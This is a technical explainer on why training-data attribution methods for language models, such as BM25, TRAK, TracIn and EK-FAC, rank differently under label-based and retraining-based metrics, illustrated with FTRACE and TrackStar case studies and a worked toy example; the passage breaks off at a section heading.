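# Why training-data attribution methods rank differently under different evaluation metrics

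## How training examples are scored and how the scores are judged

Training-data attribution traces what a trained model does back to the examples it learned from. If a language model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA", an attribution method tries to identify the training examples that led it to do so. The method gives every training example a numerical score for how much it contributed. In *dattri*, a paper that accompanies a software library of attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) mention using such scores to find wrongly labelled examples, choose training data and compensate copyright holders.

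A training example's contribution is hard to observe because each example slightly affects most of a neural network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The most direct way to measure it is to remove the example, train the model again and see what changes. This is impractical for a dataset like C4, a widely used collection of English web text with 365 million passages, because training a large model on it even once takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore devised ways to score examples with less computation, along with several tests of how good the scores are. The method that does best on one test can do poorly on another. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared their own gradient-based method with BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s. BM25 was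 better at finding passages that contain the fact in question, while the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer.

A query is the model output or test example that someone wants to trace to the training data. An attribution score is the number a method gives one training example for one query. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines a method as a function that takes a query $q$ and a training set $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and returns $n$ real numbers, one per example. Sorting the examples by these numbers gives a ranking. In what follows, a higher score means more support for the output.

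Studies differ in what they use as the query. Chang and colleagues pair each prompt with the true answer, whether or not the model gets it right. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) instead trace the large models' own responses in *LoRIF*, which introduces a compact way to store gradients. Researchers must also choose a quantity $f(q;\theta)$ to represent the output of a model with parameters $\theta$. Common choices are the loss (the penalty that training is designed to reduce, usually the negative log of the probability of the right answer), the logit (the raw score of an answer before the model converts it into a probability) and the margin (the lead of one answer over its rivals).

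### Five families of methods

Lexical methods score a training text by the words it shares with the query and never consult the model. BM25 is the usual choice. In the version that Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training*, used as a baseline, the score is, up to a constant that is the same for every text,

$$s_{\text{BM25}}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,c(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+c(z,t)}$$

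The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $N$ is the number of training texts, $N_t$ the number that contain $t$, $c(z,t)$ the number of times $t$ occurs in $z$, and $L(z)$ the length of $z$. The logarithm gives a rare surname more weight than "the". The fraction grows with each repetition of a word but levels off, so the tenth mention adds little. The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly it levels off, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty for long texts. The scores do not depend on which language model is used.

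Representation similarity compares vectors instead of words. A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers at each layer, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to get similar lists. Akyürek and colleagues average a layer's output over the positions in the text to get one vector $h$ per example, and then take the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$s_{\text{rep}}(z,q)=\frac{h(z)^\top h(q)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(q)\rVert}$$

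The vectors can also come from a separate embedding model built for search, such as Gecko, which Chang and colleagues use. Like BM25 scores, the resulting scores don't depend on the model under study. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, classes both BM25 and representation similarity as "non-attribution baselines".

Gradient similarity brings in the training process. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta L$, lists for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew, and training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Suppose the model takes one more such step on example $z$, with step size $\eta$. The parameters shift by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z)$, and to a first approximation the query's loss shifts by $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. A large positive dot product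 therefore means that practice on $z$ also helps with $q$:

$$s_{\text{grad}}(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up the dot products of the gradients for a training example $z$ and a query $q$ over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training: $s_{\text{TracIn}}(z,q)=\sum_k \nabla_\theta L(q;\theta_k)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_k)$. Akyürek and colleagues describe the underlying idea as assigning credit to $z$ for how much the query's loss changed when the model trained on it. A few unusual examples with very large gradients can dominate these sums for every query, so many implementations divide each dot product by the gradients' lengths, which gives the cosine.

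Second-order methods correct the dot product for what the rest of the training set would do. After a nudge from $z$, further training on the other examples would pull the parameters firmly back in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how strong that pull is. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, use it as follows. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the average training loss $J$ and let the model settle at its new optimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, where the total gradient must be zero: $\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z;\theta_\varepsilon)=0$. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $d\theta/d\varepsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Removing $z$ altogether amounts to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so removal should raise the query's loss by about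 $1/n$ times

$$s_{\text{IF}}(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that deep networks usually stop short of one, which can leave $H$ without a usable inverse. $H$ is also far too large to write out in full. Practical methods replace it with $G^\top G+\lambda I$, where the rows of $G$ are the gradients of the training examples and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Without the curvature term, the score reduces to gradient similarity. LiSSA approximates multiplication by the inverse through repeated small corrections, while EK-FAC splits the matrix into small factors for each layer. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection, then treats them as inputs to a logistic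 regression, a simple model for which statisticians have long had a good approximation to the effect of leaving out one example. TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, adds a correction for the optimiser and scales the corrected gradients to length one.

Datamodels start from retraining itself. Draw many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, train a model on each, and record its output on the query. Then fit a linear predictor of that output from nothing but the list of which examples were in the subset:

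$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(\beta^\top\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(q;\theta(S_j))\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for every other example, and $\theta(S_j)$ are the parameters after training on $S_j$. The coefficient $\hat\beta_i$ is the score of $z_i$. The last term pushes coefficients towards zero so that only examples with a visible effect keep a nonzero coefficient. Park and colleagues call the approach an "oracle" of sorts but explain that few people can use it, because a good fit may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

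### Metrics that compare a ranking with labels

For a long time, the standard check was to see whether the few top-scored training examples seemed sensible. Park and colleagues consider this subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike to a person without one having much influence on how a model classifies the other. A more systematic check needs a list of right answers, which researchers can create by labeling training examples in advance.

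For factual queries, the label is factual support, meaning that the training text states or entails the fact in the query. (Chang and colleagues call this "attribution" and reserve "influence" for an effect on the model.) Some datasets include these labels, such as T-REx, which pairs sentences from Wikipedia abstracts with the facts they express. Web text has no such labels, so Chang and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether a passage entails the fact. They then checked by hand 100 passages the model had marked as supporting the fact and 100 it had marked as not supporting it. The model was wrong about 13% of the first group and 11% of the second.

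Given the labels, mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, measures how far down the ranking a reader must go to find the first correct example. If $r_q$ is that position for query $q$ and $Q$ is the set of queries,

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

If the first correct texts for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 10, the mean reciprocal rank is $(1+0.5+0.1)/3\approx0.53$. Texts ranked below the first correct one don't affect it. The name recall@10 is used for two different quantities. Chang and colleagues use it for the share of queries with at least one supporting text in the top ten. In information retrieval it normally means the share of all supporting texts that appear in the top ten. Akyürek and colleagues must be using it that way, because in one of their experiments recall@10 is only 8% even though 99.5% of the examples in the top tens are correct. Their recall figures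 therefore can't be compared directly with those of Chang and colleagues.

To test whether an attribution method can find bad training data, experimenters plant some. They flip some of the class labels, or mix known unsafe conversations into a harmless dataset, and then check whether the attribution scores rank the planted examples at the top. The usual summary is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision (the share of examples so far that are bad) against recall (the share of all bad examples found so far) going down the ranking. The area is 1 if every bad example comes before every good one. A random ranking scores roughly the share of bad examples in the data, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret on its own. Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign ones, so a random ranking would score below 0.01, but it would score about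 0.2 on a dataset with a fifth of the labels flipped. Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, for which the expected score of a random ranking is always 0.5.

Here too, experimenters choose the query. Deng and colleagues rank training examples by self-influence, the score an example gets when it serves as its own query. They reason that a model can only learn a wrong label from the example that carries it. Others use a small set of examples with verified labels as queries and look for training examples that worsen predictions on them.

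Labels are practical because they require no retraining, but they don't depend on the model. A lexical method could reach a perfect MRR for a model that never trained on the texts, and a text that states a fact keeps its label even if the model had learned the fact long before it trained on that text.

### Metrics that change the training

The leave-one-out effect goes back to the obvious experiment: remove one training example, retrain, and measure the change in the model's output. With $D$ for the full training set and the sign chosen so that a helpful example gets a positive number,

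$$\Delta_i=f(q;\theta(D))-f(q;\theta(D\setminus\{z_i\}))$$

when $f$ is something like a logit, which ought to be high. When $f$ is a loss, the subtraction goes the other way round, as it does in Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. To judge a method, one correlates its scores with the measured effects. The difficulty is that a single example among thousands usually changes very little, and a neural network also comes out slightly different each time because of its random starting point and the random order of the data. Li and colleagues, testing LoRIF on a small task with 1,024 examples, measured the effect of removing just 50 of them. They repeated each removal with 50 random seeds, some 2,500 training runs in all.

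The linear datamodeling score, LDS, removes many examples at once so that the effects stand out from the noise. Park and colleagues introduced it in the TRAK paper. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, each containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, and train a model on each. Predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between outputs and predictions:

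$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\left(\big\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}s(z_i,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which replaces both lists by their ranks before correlating them. It is 1 when the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and −1 when they put them in the reverse order. The final figure is an average over queries. Multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change the result, and neither does adding a constant to them, because every subset has the same size. The metric rewards getting the relative sizes of scores right across the whole training set, including the many examples near zero that no one would look at. Its use of sums is a weakness when examples can substitute for each other. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable estimate. Bae and colleagues also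 average each subset's output over 5 to 100 retrainings to separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed.

A user who reads only the top of the list may care more about a top-$k$ removal test, which removes the $k$ highest-scored examples for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much the output changes. For classification, Bae and colleagues use 100 test examples that the original model gets right as queries, and check whether the retrained models, taken together, now get them wrong. Each method needs its own retrained models because each removes different examples, whereas an LDS evaluation can use the same random subsets for every method.

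These tests take too much computation for a language model trained on a whole corpus, so Chang and colleagues devised the tail-patch score, which needs no retraining. They take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single retrieved example with the same training settings, and measure how much the probability of the target answer changes. They do this separately for each of the ten highest-scored examples, average the ten changes, and average again over queries. The score does not depend on the order within the ten or on any lower-ranked example. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues use LDS for GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, and tail-patch scores for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are too large to retrain repeatedly.

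### The three parts of a counterfactual specification

Retraining tests and the tail-patch score all compare the actual model with one that would have existed, or could still exist, if the data had been different. A question of that kind is only complete once someone has said what is different and how the new model comes about. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a paper from September 2026, set out what has to be fixed. Their counterfactual specification consists of the behaviour measured, $B$; the change made to the training data, $P$; and the training process, $T$, that turns this change into a new model. The influence of example $z_k$ on query $q$ is then

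$$I(q,k)=\mathbb E\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}})-B(q;\theta_D)\big]$$

where $\theta_D$ are the actual parameters, $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ are the parameters after the change to $z_k$, and the expectation averages over randomness in training. Alter any of the three and $I$ becomes a different quantity. The table fills them in for each metric; a dash means that the metric has no such part.

| Metric | Behaviour measured | Change to the data | Training process | Part of the ranking that counts | Counterfactual question |
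|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | – | – | – | From the top down to the first labelled text | None |
| Recall@k | – | – | – | Top k | None |
| AUPRC for known bad examples | – | – | – | All of it | None |
| Leave-one-out effect | Chosen output, such as loss or logit | Remove one example | Retrain | Every example tested, wherever it ranks | What if this example had been missing? |
| LDS | Chosen output | Keep a random fraction of the examples | Retrain, often with several seeds | All of it | What if the model had seen only this random part? |
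| Tail-patch score | Probability of the target answer | Add one more occurrence of one retrieved example | One step from the finished model | Top k, usually 10 | What if the model saw this example once more now? |
| Top-k removal test | Chosen output, or whether the prediction flips | Remove the k highest-scored examples together | Retrain | Top k | What if all of these had been missing? |

The quantity a scoring method estimates does not always match what a metric measures. Gradient similarity approximates the effect of taking one more training step on an example, which is close to what a tail-patch score measures. Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, assuming the model then settles at a nearby optimum. This resembles leave-one-out retraining only to the extent that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of removing the example entirely.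 Datamodels are fitted to minimise the error in predicting the outputs of models trained on random subsets, which is very nearly what LDS measures.

Even representation similarity can have a specification, though a contrived one. Li and colleagues freeze the model's internal vectors, add a linear output on top, and take one step that raises this output on $z$, regardless of the label of $z$. The output on the query then rises by exactly the step size times the dot product of the vectors for $z$ and the query. The score therefore depends on neither the training label nor the model's current error on $z$.

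Approximation error is the gap between a score and the exact value of the quantity defined by the method's specification. If two methods share a specification but rank examples differently, at least one has approximation error, though the disagreement alone does not show which. If their specifications differ, both can be exactly right and still disagree, as Li and colleagues confirm with exact influence values on a small model.

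The behaviour is often the hardest part to define. People may care about whether a model gives a harmful answer when a certain phrase appears, but a yes-or-no outcome has no gradient. Researchers therefore substitute a behaviour surrogate, a differentiable quantity such as the logit, the margin or, by default, the loss. A method can then estimate the effect on the surrogate very accurately but provide little information about the behaviour.

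### Four training examples, worked by hand

An invented case is small enough to compute everything exactly. There are four training examples. $z_1$ and $z_2$ both state the fact in the query, $z_3$ supports the answer without stating it, and $z_4$ is irrelevant. A model trained on a set $S$ produces the output

$$f(S)=2\cdot[z_1\in S\ \text{or}\ z_2\in S]+3\cdot[z_3\in S]$$

where a bracket is worth 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. One statement of the fact is as good as two. With all four examples the output is $2+3=5$.

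Method A gives the scores $(1,1,0,0)$, and method B gives $(0.1,0.1,3,0)$. A ranks the two texts that state the fact highest, so its reciprocal rank is 1. B ranks $z_3$ first and a text with the right label second, so its reciprocal rank is $1/2$, and A scores higher on a label-based test.

The LDS here uses all six two-element subsets ($\alpha=1/2$). Tied values each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so the three outputs equal to 2, which occupy ranks 1 to 3, each get rank 2.

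| Subset | Output | Rank | A: sum of scores | Rank | B: sum of scores | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1,z_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| $z_1,z_3$ | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| $z_1,z_4$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| $z_2,z_3$ | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| $z_2,z_4$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| $z_3,z_4$ | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 4 |

The mean rank in each column is 3.5. Subtracting it leaves $(-1.5,\,2,\,-1.5,\,2,\,-1.5,\,0.5)$ for the outputs, $(2.5,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,-2.5)$ for A and $(-0.5,\,2,\,-2,\,2,\,-2,\,0.5)$ for B. The squares of these numbers add up to 15, 12.5 and 16.5. Multiplying the outputs' deviations by A's, subset by subset, and adding gives $-3.75-1.25=-5$; doing the same with B's gives $0.75+4+3+4+3+0.25=15$. Hence

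$$\text{LDS}_A=\frac{-5}{\sqrt{15\times12.5}}\approx-0.37,\qquad \text{LDS}_B=\frac{15}{\sqrt{15\times16.5}}\approx0.95$$

A's scores give misleading predictions of the retrained models' outputs. Their sum is highest for the subset $\{z_1,z_2\}$, where the output is lowest and the second statement of the fact adds nothing.

Removing only $z_1$ or only $z_2$ leaves the output of $f$ at 5, because the other is enough to keep it there. Removing $z_3$ lowers the output to 2, and removing $z_4$ leaves it at 5. The leave-one-out effects are therefore $(0,0,3,0)$. Their Pearson correlation is about −0.58 with A's scores and just under 1 with B's.

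In a top-2 removal test, removing A's top two examples, $z_1$ and $z_2$, leaves $\{z_3,z_4\}$ and lowers the output from 5 to 3. Removing B's top two, $z_3$ and one of the two tied texts, leaves one statement of the fact and lowers the output from 5 to 2. B wins again, but by less than one might expect from the LDS. With $k=1$ the gap is larger, since removing A's top example leaves the output at 5 while removing B's lowers it to 2.

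Removing both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lowers the output by 2 points, which their leave-one-out effects do not show. A datamodel captures some of this joint effect. Fitting it to the six subsets by least squares, without the penalty term, gives scores of $(4/3,\,4/3,\,10/3,\,1/3)$. Only the differences between these scores matter here, and each is the average change in output from swapping one example for the other. For example, replacing $z_4$ with $z_1$ raises the output by 2 if the partner is $z_3$ and by 0 if it is $z_2$. The average is 1, which is the gap between $4/3$ and $1/3$. The datamodel's sums order the subsets as B's do, so its LDS is also 0.95. No set of scores can reach an LDS of 1, because the three subsets with output 2 would need equal sums, and so $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_4$ would need equal scores. But then $\{z_1,z_3\}$ and $\{z_3,z_4\}$ would also have equal sums, although their outputs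 are 5 and 3.

A's scores match the labels for factual support perfectly, so none of this comes from approximation error in A. The tail-patch score is the only metric that the example doesn't determine, because the formula for $f$ gives the output of a model trained from scratch on $S$, not how much one more step on $z_1$ would change a model that has already seen all four examples.

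## BM25 against TRAK on facts learned in fine-tuning

An early example of such a reversal involves FTRACE, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues released in 2022 for identifying the training examples that teach a language model a particular fact, a task they named fact tracing. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary pretraining corpus, so they took a pretrained model, trained it further (fine-tuned it) on sentences containing known facts, and kept the facts that it got wrong before and right afterwards. They reasoned that the model must have learned those facts from the new sentences.

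### How FTRACE works

The main dataset, FTRACE-TREx, uses the annotated Wikipedia abstracts of TREx. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Mishal Husain, "works for" and the BBC. For every fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues blanked out the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap, producing 1,560,453 training examples. The 31,479 queries come from LAMA, a set of short template sentences about the same facts ("Mishal Husain works for ___"). A training sentence supports a query if TREx lists the query's fact among those in the sentence. The average query has 83 supporting examples, including versions of the same sentence with different gaps.

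TREx's annotation is partly automatic and sometimes loose. For instance, a sentence about Husain taking over as word pronouncer on the BBC programme *Star Spell* counts as support for the fact that Husain works for the BBC.

The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters whose pretraining data included all of Wikipedia. The right answer was among its top three guesses for 24.3% of the queries before fine-tuning and 47.4% after. The main comparison covers only queries for which the model ranked the right answer outside its top three before fine-tuning and first after it.

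Computing gradients for all 1.5 million examples would have taken too long, so the methods ranked a much smaller candidate set for each query. It contained every supporting example, BM25's 100 highest-scored examples, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples of any kind. Leaving out wrong examples can raise a method's MRR but can't lower it. BM25's MRR is exact because the set includes all of its highest-scored examples. A method that scores below BM25 here would therefore also score below it on the full data.

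BM25 with default settings beat the gradient and representation methods, with an MRR of 0.78. Representation similarity reached 0.64 and TracIn 0.49, even though Akyürek and colleagues had tuned both, for example by trying different layers of the network. TracIn rose to 0.62 when they computed it from pretraining checkpoints instead of fine-tuning checkpoints. This improvement is strange because the pretraining checkpoints date from before the model had trained on any FTRACE example, so their gradients can't reflect the steps in which it learned the facts.

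Both methods also worked best on the embedding layer, where the model turns each word into a vector before relating the words to one another. Akyürek and colleagues took this as a sign that much of representation similarity's success comes from matching words.

Real facts may put the model-based methods at a disadvantage in two ways. The model may partly know a fact already, which leaves little signal in the gradients (a problem called saturation), and the queries share many words with the supporting sentences. A second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, reduces both problems. It has 5,000 invented entities, each with four spellings such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and two wordings for each relation. The pretrained model answered none of these queries correctly, and the fine-tuned model answered 81%. On this dataset, TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1.00, representation similarity scored slightly lower,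 and BM25 scored 0.88.

So the ranking had already reversed once under the same metric. Since FTRACE-Synth removes both prior knowledge and shared wording, it doesn't show which had helped BM25 more. BM25 still led on the real facts in 2025, when Jiao and colleagues ran FTRACE again with Pythia-1b, a newer model with about a billion parameters, and a pool of 6,708 training examples. BM25 had an MRR of 0.68, and the best of six other methods had 0.35.

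### Removing the texts and training again

Park and colleagues ran TRAK on FTRACE-TREx in 2023. They followed the earlier procedure but used mT5-small, with 300 million parameters, to save computation. BM25 had an MRR of 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. They attribute the difference from the earlier TracIn figures to the change of model. TRAK did much better than TracIn, an older gradient method, but still far worse than BM25, a formula that doesn't use the model.

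They then tested whether each method's top-ranked texts affected what the model learned. They picked 50 facts that the model had answered correctly only after fine-tuning, and made three reduced versions of the training data. For the first, they deleted the 500 examples that TRAK scored highest for each fact, which came to 17,914 examples after merging the 50 lists. For the second, they did the same with BM25's scores and deleted 18,146 examples. For the third, they deleted all 10,780 examples labeled as supporting any of the 50 facts. Each deletion removed only about 1% of the data. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on each reduced dataset and tested the new models on the 50 facts, averaging over eight models.

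Deleting the training examples TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 34%, while deleting BM25's choices lowered it by 10%. Deleting every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered it by 12%, although one would expect that deletion to do the most damage.

Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's poor MRR is "an artifact of the FTRACE-TREX benchmark rather than a flaw of TRAK itself". They offer three reasons why a text could matter without being labeled as support. First, the labels may contain errors, though Park and colleagues doubt that errors alone could produce such a large gap. Second, the model may combine facts. For example, it could infer which country has the largest pyramid from "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", but neither sentence would be labeled as support. Third, the model may learn a language pattern. A sentence that calls a person from Bulgaria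 "Bulgarian" can help it predict that a person from Korea is "Korean".

They distinguish fact tracing, which means finding a source that supports a statement, from behaviour tracing, which means finding the data that caused a particular model to produce the statement. A search engine can do fact tracing without reference to any model, but the answer in behaviour tracing has to depend on the model.

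### A rerun with a control

Park and colleagues measured each drop from a baseline of 100%, because they had chosen 50 facts that the original model answered correctly. This baseline is too high, because a model that starts from a different random seed will miss some of those facts even with all the data in place. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured this shortfall when they repeated the test in October 2026, again with mT5-small and 50 facts. Models that they retrained on the full data got only 86% of the facts right on average, with a range of 80% to 92%. If the 2023 models varied as much, the drops of 10% and 12% for BM25 and the labelled texts could be entirely due to the change of seed.

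Yu and colleagues subtracted this shortfall and deleted the same number of examples for every method. The table shows their results for the largest number, 11,522, which is the number of labelled supporting examples for the 50 facts. The last column covers other newly learned facts with the same relations, such as other people's employers.

| Deleted examples | Share of supporting examples deleted | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts with the same relations (points) |
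|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled support | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Gradient dot product, ordinary loss | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK as published | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds only | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, ordinary loss | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |

The general finding from 2023 still holds. Deleting every labelled statement of the facts does little damage, and deleting the examples ranked highest by some model-based methods does several times as much, even though it leaves most of those statements in place. But TRAK did not repeat its earlier success in this setting. The published version did no better than the labels and somewhat worse than BM25, though BM25's figure comes from only three retrainings and has a standard error of 5 points. Yu and colleagues computed the scores from a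 single model, whereas the original experiment averaged over ten, and they left formatting tokens out of the loss. Either change could explain part of the difference in TRAK's results.

A single factor in the formula made most of the difference. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right word in a training example, the gradients of the ordinary loss and of the negative log-odds are related by

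$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The ordinary gradient and the gradient of the log-odds point in the same direction, but the ordinary gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes sure of the word. An example with $p=0.99$ gets a fiftieth of the weight of one with $p=0.5$, even if the model is sure only because it memorised that example. TRAK starts from the log-odds and then multiplies by a similar factor. Without that factor, the drop in the removal test rose from 8 points to 40. This is the same saturation problem, but it affects the training examples, and whether TRAK beats BM25 on removal can depend on this one term.

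### Why the supporting texts mattered so little

In the rerun, models fine-tuned without any of the labelled support still answered about three quarters of the 50 queries correctly. The most obvious explanation is that they had learned the facts earlier. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, and as Akyürek and colleagues note, a correct answer can be "close to the surface" before fine-tuning brings it out. Their filter partly guarded against this by requiring the correct answer to be outside the pretrained model's top three. Park and colleagues, and later Yu and colleagues, required only that the pretrained model's answer be wrong, so the correct answer could have been its second choice. A little fine-tuning on any sentences about employers might then be enough to move "BBC" into first place.

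The last column of the table fits this account. The deletions that hurt the 50 facts most also hurt other facts with the same relations, while facts with different relations changed by 4 points at most. Yu and colleagues infer that some of the highest-ranked texts teach the model how to answer a type of question. That can't explain the whole effect, because the drop on the 50 facts was about three times the drop on the related facts. Subtracting the second drop from the first, as a crude correction, leaves 28 points for the better version of TRAK, 29 for EK-FAC with log-odds and 13 for BM25. The simple gradient dot product with log-odds falls to 14, which nearly eliminates its lead over BM25.

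Texts that share the query's answer are another possible cause of the different rankings. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on using language models to check for factual support, gives the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___". TracIn's second-ranked result was a sentence about something found in "Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, ___, Mississippi", where the missing word is also "Maryland". This is a mistake according to the labels, but the sentence trains the model to write "Maryland" in a gap, and deleting hundreds like it could make that answer less likely. It is unclear whether TRAK's lists contain many such sentences.

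Repetition also complicates the three deletions in different ways. With 83 supporting examples per query, deleting one would probably change nothing, and a deletion that misses a quarter of them, as BM25's did, may leave enough to teach the fact. The third deletion removed all the labelled examples, so repetition could explain its result only if the fact survived in texts that TREx failed to label or in sentences that imply it. Akyürek and colleagues mention a model that learns that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence about Honolulu.

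All of this makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the fine-tuning data. If it had learned a fact in pretraining, the text it learned from was never among the candidates, so neither BM25 nor TRAK could have found it. Running the removal test on the invented facts in FTRACE-Synth would settle this, since no model could have learned them in pretraining.

### Whether the benchmark is at fault

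TRAK also had an advantage in the removal test, which deletes 500 examples per fact and retrains the model. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict the outputs of retrained models, and it predicted them well for image and text classifiers. BM25 was designed to rank documents by the words they share with a query. Neither BM25's small effect in the removal test nor TRAK's MRR of 0.42 shows that the method fails at the task it was designed for.

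Akyürek and colleagues defined fact tracing as identifying the examples that "taught" the model to make an assertion, which is a claim about causes, but they used factual support as a proxy. The best evidence for Park and colleagues' view of the benchmark is that the model still gets most of the facts right after all the supporting examples are deleted. This result doesn't depend on TRAK or any other attribution method, and it puts the benchmark at fault in the sense that factual support fails as a proxy for what taught the model.

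TRAK is a poor tool for a person who wants to check a model's claim against a source, because that person needs a text that states the claim. The labels are a reasonable test for this purpose, so TRAK's low score is not just an artifact. Chen and colleagues later defined fact tracing as a search for supporting evidence, whatever its effect on the model. Chang and colleagues moved the comparison to a pretraining corpus and measured whether a text supports a fact separately from its effect on the model.

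### BM25 and paraphrased queries

Even as a way to find support, BM25 has an obvious weakness. LAMA's templates and Wikipedia's sentences often use the same words, so a high MRR on FTRACE-TREx may partly reflect how the queries happen to be phrased. Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 queries and a pool of 10,000 training examples. They ran each query through an openly available paraphrasing model and let BM25 search again. The share of supporting texts among its results fell at every depth:

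| Results counted | Original queries | Paraphrased queries |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

BM25 lost about a quarter of its precision after paraphrasing, so shared wording accounts for part of its lead. It probably kept the rest because names like "Mishal Husain" are much harder to paraphrase than phrases like "works for", and BM25's formula gives rare names the most weight. Even with the original wording, TracIn ranked a supporting text first for only 19% of the queries.

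Word overlap also doesn't distinguish support from contradiction. In another dataset, which pairs claims with revised versions of Wikipedia sentences, Chen and colleagues searched for evidence that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million unique visitors a month. BM25's first result put the number at over 221 million, which supports the claim. Its second result was nearly identical but put the number at over 95 million.

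## TrackStar against BM25 on the pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model

FTRACE did not establish which facts the model had learned before fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, so they had every text the models had seen. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, which contains 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the largest model, they compared BM25 with several gradient methods, including their own TrackStar, and judged each ranking by factual support and by the tail-patch score.

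### Queries and candidate texts

The facts again come from T-REx. Chang and colleagues wrote a template for each of 97 relations, such as "is located in the following country:", for the model to complete. They sampled 5,415 of 1.2 million facts, balanced by how many C4 passages mention both the subject and the object, a count that ranges from fewer than ten to as many as a million. They also limited the number of facts that all three models got wrong. Partly for this reason, the largest model gets about 71% of the sampled facts right, compared with 32.4% on such prompts in general.

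The methods first ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, of which an average of 2.5 support each fact. A sentence counted as support if T-REx's annotations placed the whole fact inside it, or if it came from a supporting abstract and named both entities. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the name-matching rule slightly biases the labels towards word overlap, which helps BM25. They chose these sentences for their labels and did not draw them from C4, so the model did not necessarily learn from a high-ranked sentence.

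The methods then ranked all 365 million passages of C4, some as long as 2,048 tokens. For these passages, Chang and colleagues got the labels for factual support from a separate language model, a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters.

### How TrackStar scores a passage

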